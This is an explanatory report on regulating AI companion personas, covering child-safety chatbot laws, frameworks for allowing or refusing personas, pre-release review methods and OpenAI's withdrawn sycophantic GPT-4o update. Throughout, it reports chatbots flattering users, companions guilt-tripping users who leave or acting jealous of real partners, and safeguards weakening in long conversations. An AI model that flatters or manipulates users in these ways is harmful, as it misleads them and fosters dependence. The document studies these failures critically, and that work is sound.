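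The rule restricts how a chatbot uses information, so a company may still store it. It covers information about a user's health, wellbeing and "matters personal to the user", with no exception for safety. It applies after 12 hours or as soon as a new session begins. The law doesn't define a session, so a child who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later may have started a new one.

A chatbot could handle the allergy without memory by mentioning peanuts to everyone who asks about that bar. Suicidal thoughts are harder to handle this way. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot at 10 p.m. that she wants to die, and at 4 p.m. the next day asks a seemingly ordinary question about a medicine. A chatbot with access to the earlier conversation could respond to the danger. Otherwise, it would have to either treat every teenager who asks about medicine as a possible suicide risk or answer her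 as it would anyone else.

The KIDS Act would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where reuse is necessary for safety. This rule is better for the 14-year-old, but a provider can use her disclosure the next day only if it has kept a record of one of the most private things a child can say. Someone also has to decide when reuse is necessary. It probably is for an allergy, but a child's complaint about an argument with a parent could be routine or the first sign of abuse.

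The evidence doesn't clearly support banning memory to limit attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, access to past conversations had little effect on how attached people became. That trial studied adults, and children might react differently to a chatbot that remembers them over several years. The evidence for restricting memory on safety grounds is stronger. Guo and colleagues found that stored personal details made every model they tested more likely to answer harmful requests. A chatbot that remembers a child's depression may respond to a dangerous question with more care, or it may treat the question as more legitimate.

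Providers can avoid part of this trade-off. OpenAI's distress alerts can go to a parent at once, so the chatbot doesn't need to remember the conversation the next day. This won't help a child whose parents haven't linked their accounts or are the source of the problem. New York's rule applies to information acquired "from the user", so on a literal reading, a parent could enter an allergy in the account settings and the chatbot could use it at any time. A provider could also keep a short safety record for each child and use it only to warn, refuse or suggest help, never to make conversation. The European proposal seems to allow this, but New York would have to add a safety exception to permit it.

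### The case for strict rules

Supporters of S9051B argue that features companies chose to build are already harming children. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, who said lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. No court has decided that claim, but because it concerns a general assistant, it is a reason not to limit the law to companion apps.

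The bill's sponsors also objected to chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells supports this objection, since five of the six companion apps they tested used tactics to keep users from leaving. In the French survey, 14 percent of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI confided in it. Lawmakers who wait for trials on children may never get them, because such trials would be unethical.

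Common Sense Media supported the bill, which the attorney general's office helped write, according to the group's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Its founder, Jim Steyer, called the bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

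### Objections to the laws

Vague wording is the most practical problem for a product team. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the New York categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organization gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could count as flattery even if it is the encouragement a frightened child needs to keep talking.

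The law doesn't clearly state whether one unexpected reply is enough for a violation. If every flattering reply counted separately, a thousand of them could cost a provider $25 million. No provider can currently guarantee that its model will never flatter anyone, and even Pulipaka and colleagues' most balanced prompt didn't eliminate sycophancy. A provider may therefore make its teen version cold, which would comply with the law but might also discourage a child from asking for help. California's SB 1119, signed in September, instead calls for reasonable measures against harmful behaviour.

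Industry groups raise similar objections to the definitions. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned Connecticut's legislators that their bill could cover customer service chats, educational platforms and accessibility tools. The final laws in every state but Hawaii exempt business or other narrow uses. This answers part of the complaint, but a broad educational assistant may still not be exempt.

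Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that S9051B raises First Amendment concerns. *Model Legislation*, from the conservative think tank EPPC, tries to prepare for this objection by advising states to make clear that they are regulating a product's features and not its content. That distinction works well for streaks, notifications and memory, which a company can switch off without changing any particular statement. It is harder to apply to opinions and flattery, because a court would have to look at what the chatbot said. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but higher courts have not yet settled the question.

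Critics also worry that minors could lose educational tools. Tech:NYC says the law could force companies to limit tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, and The Business Council (2026), which represents New York employers, argued that an earlier version would deprive minors of essential learning. Much of this loss is avoidable, since a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to care about the student. The rule on memory is a more serious obstacle, because a good tutor remembers that a student struggled with fractions last week, and it is unclear whether that counts as a personal matter.

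The Business Council also wanted the state to see how its first companion law worked before passing another. That law had been in force only since November 2025. But it gives minors no extra protections, so waiting would have shown little about whether they need them.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills, which could leave companies facing different rules in different states. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The survey of French families suggests that parental controls alone would not be enough. Her preference for targeted safeguards is more persuasive, and it would support the rules on secrecy and self-harm better than the rule on opinions.

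An alternative is to protect everyone and rely less on age. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, has drafted a model bill that covers all chatbots and all users. It argues that chatbots are products and that companies should answer for the harm they cause. Shen and colleagues' simulations of young adults suggest that adults can be vulnerable too.

Providers can apply this idea without waiting for a law. They can stop personas from encouraging secrecy, falsely claiming a professional licence or pleading with users to stay, since adults lose nothing worth keeping when those features are removed for everyone. This also protects minors whom the age check misses. Providers need to know a user's age for romance, long-term memory and strong opinions, because those features are valuable to many adults.

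## Criteria proposed for allowing, restricting or refusing an option

Once a provider knows that a user is an adult, the law mostly lets the provider decide which personas to offer. Adults are entitled to make their own choices, including about their attachments, but companies are responsible for harm they could have foreseen from products they design and sell. Several researchers have tried to write rules that respect both principles.

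### The case for letting adults choose

Adults choose their friends, partners and newspapers without a company's permission, and some of those choices turn out badly. People don't expect a phone company to block calls to a partner it considers unsuitable. A provider that refuses to offer an affectionate persona because it disapproves of the relationship claims similar authority over its users' private lives, and it usually knows far less about their circumstances than they do.

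Refusing customization isn't neutral either, because somebody chose the default. Customization gives everyone else some say in how the model responds. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which companies shape how a model responds using ratings from small groups of paid workers, typically fewer than 100 people and mostly in the United States. In one project the paper cites, five contractors supplied half of the data.

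Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, similarly argues that training on combined ratings serves people with minority preferences poorly. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the model will be direct with everybody. Someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style will get answers that suit them poorly in all three. A companion persona may be valuable to the few people who want one, even if most people have no use for it.

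*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes how users in China responded to new national rules on AI companions. They called the restrictions "one-size-fits-all" for treating adults like minors and long-term users like casual ones, and they disputed the assumption that attachment to a companion is unhealthy dependence. One wrote that protective measures should not "simply eliminate access or curtail users' choices". A provider that restricts people for their own good should at least know what they consider good for them, although their statements can't show that companions are harmless.

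There is also a practical argument for allowing affectionate chatbots. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability* that people who lose one don't gain a human friend. They expect many to move to freely downloadable models or role-play communities with fewer safeguards. This may well happen, but the paper doesn't estimate how often. If a provider relies on this argument alone, it would also excuse any product that a less responsible provider already offers.

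### The case for holding providers responsible

Unlike a friend, an AI companion is controlled by a company. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that a friend has her own character and has to answer for it when confronted. A companion's provider decides how it talks, what it remembers and what it refuses, but takes no part in the conversation, so a user who complains to the character is complaining to something that made none of those decisions. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls for words that Cyrano feeds to Christian. Even if she knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to those words, because they weren't his.

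Lange argues for provider responsibility by comparing providers to firms that employ human advisers. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't later excuse herself by saying she never formally promised anything, because she led the client to rely on her. If her firm wrote the scripts and follow-up routines that produced the trust, the firm has obligations too. The provider of an AI companion is in the same position as the firm. It designs the memory, warmth and apparent self-disclosure, knows that these features make people rely on the product, and profits from that reliance.

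Lange argues that months of attentive, personal conversation create expectations that a disclaimer doesn't remove, so a provider can't defend itself by pointing to its terms of service or saying that users know they are talking to software. Lange also argues that encouraging expectations of commitment that a product can't meet is wrong, even if nobody is hurt. This is a serious reason against such a design, though other reasons can outweigh it. Lange thinks a company that profits from the expectations is in a weaker position to claim that other reasons outweigh this one.

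The argument about reliance is stronger than the claim about unmet expectations, which depends on what users expect. Some adults may want to feel loved without believing that anyone has made them a promise. Lange replies that the design produces the expectation whatever the user believes. Researchers could test this psychological claim by asking long-term users what they think their companion owes them.

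The two principles conflict less than they seem to. A user who picks an affectionate character hasn't also chosen the notification schedule or the reward for a daily streak. The provider can let the user choose the relationship and still be responsible for the features it added. The principles do conflict when the trait the user wants also makes them dependent, as warmth may.

### Frameworks that draw a line

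Kirk, who later led the month-long companion trial, and her colleagues proposed three tiers of control in 2023. The first contains restrictions that nobody can lift, such as those on terrorist content, and the company that supplies the model must enforce them. In the second, that company or the one running the app adds its own rules. In the third, users set their preferences within those limits. The tiers resemble the authority levels in OpenAI's Model Spec.

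Kirk and colleagues would let a user have a rude or sarcastic model but not a racist or extremist one. They suggest a model might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. But they leave open which principles should determine what goes in each tier. Their framework therefore gives clearer guidance on who should decide whether to allow a romantic companion than on whether to allow one.

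Gârbacea would allow free personalization of behaviours that mainly affect the user, such as tone, length and format. Personalization would need safeguards, including transparency and a way to override what the system has learned, for political or other value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users. Factual accuracy, safety information and the handling of content that harms others would have to stay the same for everyone.

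Accuracy is on the fixed list even though a wrong answer about chest pain mainly harms the person who asked, so Gârbacea seems to divide options by how serious the harm is as much as by who suffers it. Tone is a less safe category than it looks, because making a model warmer can make it less accurate. A team can use the three groups to make a first guess about an option, but it has to test the option before relying on the guess.

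Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat personalization as a "constrained objective modifier". A system first removes every action that breaks a constraint, then picks the one that best satisfies the user's preferences:

*allowed(c) = every action a that meets all constraints active in context c*

*choice(c) = the action in allowed(c) with the highest preference score*

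This criterion was written for a model selecting its next action, but a product team can use it to compare versions of a persona. In this hypothetical example, the team allows an error rate of at most 12 percent.

| Version | User rating out of 100 | Wrong answers | Rating minus error rate | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 60 | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Friendly | 70 | 11% | 59 | Yes |
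| Devoted | 85 | 18% | 67 | No |

A team that subtracts errors from ratings will release the devoted version, because its popularity outweighs its errors, while a team that applies the limit first will release the friendly one. A heavier penalty for errors would also change the result here, but a popular enough persona could still be released.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that scores that leave out the context can't settle a decision. Suppose the friendly version gets the same two scores from adults and from 14-year-olds. A rule that uses only those scores has to treat both groups alike, even if the persona should be available only to adults. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that numerical scores can look more precise than they are, and that more work is needed on who has the authority to set the constraints.

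Researchers who study relationships start from what people owe one another. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, use four values: benefit, flourishing (the chance to grow as a person), autonomy and care. They set a minimum standard that rules out inappropriate relationships without defining a good one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) does the same, on the grounds that users may reasonably disagree about what a good relationship is.

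Flourishing is the hardest of the four to apply. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who likes that a robot comes without the "baggage, attitude, ego" of a person. They worry that someone used to a partner who never resists may come to expect the same from people. But they don't think everyone has to use AI for self-improvement. A provider that demanded it would be making the kind of judgment about its users' lives that defenders of autonomy object to.

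Xu and colleagues propose that a system respond to the situation in a conversation, such as physical danger, severe distress or growing attachment. They reject both uniform restrictions and special rules for lists of vulnerable groups. For example, a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her spouse belongs to several groups, and the rules for each may conflict. Belonging to a group would make the system more cautious from the start, which they consider indispensable for children, but it wouldn't decide the response.

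Defining vulnerability by a person's situation describes people better than a list of vulnerable groups does, since a death or a diagnosis can make somebody vulnerable within a day. A provider therefore can't approve a persona once and assume it will always suit the same user. But Xu and colleagues concede that current systems can't reliably recognise these situations and adjust to them.

### Seven criteria and what reviewers can measure

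These frameworks and the two arguments behind them yield seven criteria. Reviewers can already test some of them well and others hardly at all.

| Criterion | Question for a reviewer | What reviewers can measure now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Does the option cause more errors or more agreement with false beliefs? | Both, by running the same prompts with and without it |
| Harm to others | Could it hurt people who didn't choose it? | Abusive output, but not slow effects on society |
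| Visible harm | Would users notice the damage in time to stop? | Gaps between what users report and what tests find |
| Vulnerability | Could ordinary behaviour seriously hurt this user now? | Some open distress, but few gradual changes |
| Informed consent | Did the user choose freely, with enough information? | What users understood, but not how free an attached user is |
| Ease of leaving | Can the user stop without pressure or loss? | Replies to goodbyes and notifications, but less of the emotional cost |
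| Later endorsement | Would the user make the same choice again? | Survey answers, which can mislead |

Truthfulness is the least disputed criterion. Both Gârbacea and Zhou et al. refuse to sacrifice it for user satisfaction, although a persona may still say false things in a story the user has asked for.

The argument from autonomy is strongest when people can see how an option affects them. Users will switch off a preset that irritates them, but they are less likely to notice growing dependence because, according to Xu and colleagues, it usually feels like things going well.

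The dispute over vulnerability is partly about privacy. Xu and colleagues want a system to detect when someone is becoming attached, which they say shows only across many conversations. They also want it to infer as little as possible and never label a user permanently. Detecting a change over several months seems to require keeping some record of it. Zhou and colleagues would require stronger consent before a system predicts anyone's emotional state. A provider may have to choose between protecting lonely users and not analysing their feelings.

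Manzini and colleagues borrow their test of consent from medicine. Consent is valid only if a person has the capacity to give it, nobody else controls the decision, and the person knows the relevant facts. Someone who clicks "accept" on the first day can't fully know those facts, because nobody can foresee everything they will later use an assistant for. Attachment may also make the decision less free, because someone who dreads losing a companion will find it hard to refuse its new terms. Xu and colleagues go further and say that a system should never treat a user's agreement as authorization. Taken literally, that would make consent almost worthless. A better approach is to ask again after some weeks of use, when the person knows what the relationship is like.

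Later endorsement would bring the two principles together, because it lets users judge the harm for themselves. Manzini and colleagues distinguish what people click on from what they would want after informed reflection, and social media has shown how far those can diverge. But regret is difficult to interpret, because a survey can't easily separate regret about the companion from shame about what other people think. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults' relationships with AI companions, one participant who had ended hers said, "Part of me wishes that it had never happened at all." Others felt ashamed after reading comments that people turn to AI because nobody loves them, or kept the relationship secret to avoid such judgments.

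Gârbacea warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want and then appears to serve their wishes. People whose standards have changed this way may sincerely approve of the result, so their endorsement can make an option look better than it is. Providers can reduce this problem by asking people what they want before they start and again later, including those who have stopped using the product.

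No formula combines the seven criteria. Two of them, truthfulness and harm to others, are suitable as limits that apply however popular an option is. The other five indicate how far to trust a user's choice. A provider has little reason to overrule users who can see the harm and leave easily, but the fact that users chose an option is a much weaker defence for allowing it when they can do neither.

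### An emoji control and a sarcastic preset

Every framework here would allow an emoji control. The user sees the effect immediately, can reverse it in seconds, and risks nothing by trying it. The provider still has to check that only the emoji change, since OpenAI once had to reverse an update meant to adjust the length of a model's responses. Briefly comparing answers at each setting is enough, and asking users for consent or checking their age would waste their time.

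A sarcastic preset is also mainly a matter of taste. Its advantage over a flattering one is that users who dislike being mocked will know it. The frameworks differ on how far taste should decide whether to allow the preset. Kirk and colleagues use sarcasm as an example of an acceptable choice, and Gârbacea puts tone among the behaviours that are free to personalize. Xu and colleagues think a joke that is harmless to a user on most days can hurt them when they are in severe distress and less able to cope with a badly judged remark.

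The provider can satisfy all of these criteria by allowing a sarcastic preset and making the model drop the sarcasm in a crisis. Reviewers would test it with messages about a failed exam, a bereavement and a wish to die, and check that the sarcasm stops where it should. A model that turned solemn at every small disappointment would also fail a user who asked for sarcasm. The persona can tease the user about his cooking, but his request for sarcasm doesn't permit contempt for an ethnic group.

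### An assistant that shares the user's politics

The frameworks differ more on this option. Kirk and colleagues would permit it within democratic limits, and Gârbacea would require safeguards. OpenAI's rules make objectivity the default but let users explicitly change it.

The main objection is that users may not notice how agreement affects their judgment. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people considered an assistant more competent when it shared their view, so a person could easily mistake agreement for knowledge.

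Harm to others is possible but difficult to establish. Kirk and colleagues worry that millions of agreeable assistants would drive political groups further apart. No study described here has measured that, and one person's assistant would have a negligible effect. Refusing the option also has a drawback, since a single even-handed assistant for everyone might make public debate less varied. Gârbacea cites research in which people who had used language models heavily wrote nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

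A provider can let an option change which values the assistant emphasizes, but not which facts it reports. Suppose two users ask whether to support a higher minimum wage, and one cares most about low-paid workers and the other about small businesses. The assistant can give more weight to what each user cares about, but it should report the same evidence on wages and job losses to both. Reviewers can test this by asking the same factual questions under opposite political settings and comparing the answers, including which studies the model leaves out.

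The user should also have to ask for the setting. If the assistant infers his politics from old conversations and begins to agree without telling him, he hasn't consented to the bias and can't correct for it. The option is defensible if he explicitly requests it, the facts stay the same whatever the setting, and he can get opposing arguments whenever he wants them. The democratic limit that Kirk and colleagues propose would still be controversial, because the provider would have to decide which parties and movements fall outside it.

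### A therapist persona

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines what happens when an AI fills a role that people associate with care, though it has no motive of its own to care for anyone. Manzini and colleagues note that we tell a therapist things we wouldn't tell a shopkeeper because we expect confidentiality. A persona called "therapist" encourages users to disclose the same kinds of things, but the provider may store what they say, and no professional has taken on a duty to them. Lange's objection to expectations that a product can't meet is most persuasive in this case.

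Kirk and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the risks of using personalised models for mental health or emotional support outweighed the benefits. They cited privacy, people's tendency to treat the model as human, and unequal access, since richer patients might see a professional while poorer ones got the chatbot. Xu and colleagues oppose refusing all such conversations, because some isolated people have found them helpful. Models have improved much since 2023, which weakens the case for a complete ban, but improving a model's answers doesn't make the conversation confidential or give anyone a professional duty to the user.

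The provider should therefore refuse a persona that claims to be a clinician, but consider one that offers support without making that claim. For the second kind, Manzini and colleagues suggest borrowing from therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with emotional distance. The persona could, for example, be kind to a user who is upset without saying that it missed her.

Xu and colleagues warn that a model can comfort a person in physical danger so well that she puts off getting help. Safety testing has to cover this failure. A reviewer who scored only empathy would rate that conversation highly, so the test should also record how soon the persona plainly tells her to call for help. A warning at sign-up can't replace these checks, because consent is weakest in a crisis, when a person may not be able to weigh the risks of confiding in a chatbot.

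### A romantic companion for verified adults

Xu and colleagues criticise uniform restrictions, but their rules for conversations in which attachment is growing forbid endearments, claims of exclusivity and simulated unique intimacy. A romantic companion can hardly do without endearments, so in practice their framework comes close to refusing romantic companions. Kirk and colleagues would leave the decision to the provider, and Gârbacea's safeguards for emotional conversations would allow the option. Lange thinks there is a strong moral reason against such products as companies now design them, but that it can sometimes be outweighed.

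Verifying that a user is an adult helps establish their capacity to choose an option, but they also need to know what they are choosing. A useful notice would state that, in the month-long companion trial, relationship-seeking models increased attachment but didn't measurably improve mental health.

Users' accounts show which parts of the design to remove. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a woman describes a companion that seemed like a gentleman at first, then insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. Another woman's companion was jealous of her real boyfriend, and when she travelled to see him, it sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. To placate it, she began calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend". Other users complained that their companions turned every subject into sex.

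These companions fail the criterion of being easy to leave, and the jealous one could also have damaged the user's relationship with someone who never agreed to be involved. A provider could avoid both problems and still allow romance by permitting affection and flirtation but refusing jealousy directed at real people, messages that interrupt the user's time with them, and rewards for daily use. It could also let an adult request a jealous lover within a story, provided the character stops acting jealous when the user mentions a real boyfriend or wants to leave.

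The remaining uncertainty is about people who become dependent on a companion that does none of these things. Nobody has a reliable test for such dependence, and Manzini and colleagues list developing one among their recommendations. Refusing the companion to every adult until a test exists would deprive many people of something they value, to prevent a harm of unknown frequency. Offering it without limits would leave users with all the risk of a product the company profits from.

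A restricted release is the most defensible choice, provided the company tracks what happens to its users. It could ask them at the start how much time they want to spend with the companion and whom they hope to keep seeing, then ask again after three months and a year. Before launch, it should decide what results would make it stop offering the companion to new users, because by the time it interprets the answers, it will already have subscribers to lose.

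## Reviewing an option before release

A pre-release review uses criteria like these to decide whether to release an option. OpenAI has explained its reviews in unusual detail because it approved a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. It also spent five months planning an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT before shelving it.

### The steps of a review

Suppose a provider wants to add a preset called Encouraging, which praises effort and helps users stay motivated. A full review would have eight steps.

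| Step | What the team might do for Encouraging |
| --- | --- |
| State the purpose | Write down that the preset should help people finish difficult tasks |
| List who could be harmed | Include someone about to put her savings into a bad idea, someone in a manic episode, and a teenager whom the age check misses |
| Test | Compare its errors, flattery and responses to a crisis with the default's |
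| Consult outsiders | Ask psychiatrists to try the preset and read test conversations |
| Decide | Have a named person allow, restrict or refuse it, and answer objections in writing |
| Release to a few | Offer it to a small group of adult volunteers |
| Monitor | Follow complaints, signs of distress and changes in use for several weeks |
| Stop if necessary | Withdraw the preset if it exceeds limits set in advance |

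Although stopping is the last step, the team should set the limits for it before seeing any test results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose limits that the preset already meets. The team also has to define the purpose early, because the purpose determines what counts as success. If the Encouraging preset is meant to help people finish their work, a rise in daily visits doesn't show that it succeeds. Reviewing an emoji control could take an afternoon, while reviewing a companion might take months.

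Companies can often foresee who might be hurt. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In 2020, OpenAI's staff closely examined Replika, an app that then ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

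### How OpenAI approved a flattering update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

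The update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |
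| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of launch decisions. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the problem was already known and could be measured.

OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because users liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. These traits may well have brought people back, in which case the usage figures and the testers' objection were evidence of the same behaviour.

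Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. The company says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the people who made the decision. A written list of objections, with a reply to each, would have prevented that.

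OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the earlier version it restored as more balanced, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A provider should run its new tests on the fallback version too, or it may replace one flattering model with another.

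In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised several changes to its reviews:

- Personality, reliability, hallucination and deception can each block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
- Launch tests include sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
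- Release notes explain known limitations, even for subtle updates.

The first change matters most, because it gives testers' judgement some weight against a popular result, but it is also the hardest to keep. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company with that goal will find it hard to block a version that brings people back.

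### How many tests a persona needs

ChatGPT's four style controls have three levels each, which gives users 81 combinations before they choose a preset. The default personality and six presets raise the total to 567. Saved memories and custom instructions make the number far larger.

Each combination also needs many prompts, because serious failures are rare. To compare a persona with the default, a team needs roughly this many prompts for each version:

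*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the default's failure rate, and *p₂* is the higher rate that the team wants to be able to detect. The value of *z₁* is 1.96 if the team uses the usual 5 percent significance level, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value of *z₂* is 0.84 if it wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent:

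*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300*

The number grows quickly as failures become rarer, even when the persona doubles the rate each time.

| Failure rate, default to persona | Prompts for each version |
| --- | --- |
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A team that runs 200 prompts and sees no significant difference has therefore learned very little about rare failures. Giving both versions the same prompts, as the persona effect measure does, can reduce the number needed. If the persona failed on every prompt where the default failed, plus some others, about 780 prompts would be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the team would still need about 2,300.

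Running 2,300 prompts on all 567 combinations would take about 1.3 million replies and produce false alarms. Even if every combination were exactly as safe as the default, about 28 of the 566 comparisons would show a significant difference by chance, so the team would have to retest those with new prompts.

Software testers often deal with this problem by testing every pair of settings instead of every combination. For ChatGPT's menu, 21 well-chosen combinations cover every pair, such as Friendly with extra warmth, or extra warmth with fewer emoji. Testing them would require about 48,000 replies. An automated judge can score that many, while a person reading one a minute would need about 800 hours.

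Testing settings in pairs misses problems that appear only when three or more combine. The team should therefore also test the larger combinations that people use most and those it expects to be worst, such as Friendly with both warmth and enthusiasm turned up.

### Harm that builds over weeks

A test of single replies can miss a companion's worst effects, partly because regular users receive so many replies. Suppose a companion discourages the user from seeing a friend once in every thousand replies. A test of 500 replies would have a 61 percent chance of finding no examples, but someone who receives 20 replies a day would have a 45 percent chance of getting at least one within a month.

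Some harm also comes from a pattern of replies, and a judge who reads each reply separately will miss it. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is a kind thing to tell somebody once, but it is harmful if a companion writes it every evening to a person who is gradually giving up on his friends.

Models can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and giving suitable advice. But according to Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, it couldn't recognize harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

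Users also change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a rating collected on the first day would have captured people's liking for the relationship-seeking models but missed most of the sadness they later felt when conversations ended.

A small release to real users is the best way to look for slow harm, but it has to be larger and longer than a typical A/B test. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's calculation. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. By the formula above, detecting a persona that doubled this rate would take about 33,600 people in each group. A provider can't responsibly wait for enough people to become ill to reveal the difference, so it has to watch for earlier signs, such as very long sessions, lost sleep or users who say they have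 stopped seeing friends.

Monitoring catches a problem only if someone is looking for it. In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. The company has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which gives it a better chance of noticing harm but somewhat reduces users' privacy.

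### The adult mode decision

OpenAI announced its adult mode before it had completed most of the steps in a review. Altman wrote on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, under a principle of treating "adult users like adults". The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that he hadn't told his staff in advance. Hours before the post, the company had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* lists its members, who include a psychology professor who designs digital games for mental health and a former paediatrician who led a health foundation.

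The council discussed the plan in January 2026 and opposed it unanimously. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find a way to access it. One warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Some employees also worried that the feature would encourage compulsive use, lead people to increasingly extreme content and displace real relationships.

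OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch but said adult mode was still coming. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises that report. The table separates OpenAI's own explanations from those from unnamed people or press accounts.

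| Reason | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI wanted to work on other products first | OpenAI, early March |
| Internal concerns and technical challenges | OpenAI, early March |
| It wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment | OpenAI, late March |
| Investors saw little profit for the risk to its reputation | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission | Press reports |
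| Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter | Press reports |
| Age prediction mistook too many minors for adults | Press reports |

These reasons are compatible, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive. The unanimous advice evidently wasn't enough by itself, since OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two more months. But the company stopped before any user had the option, so it didn't have to take the feature away from subscribers.

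ChatGPT's adult mode is on hold rather than cancelled. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

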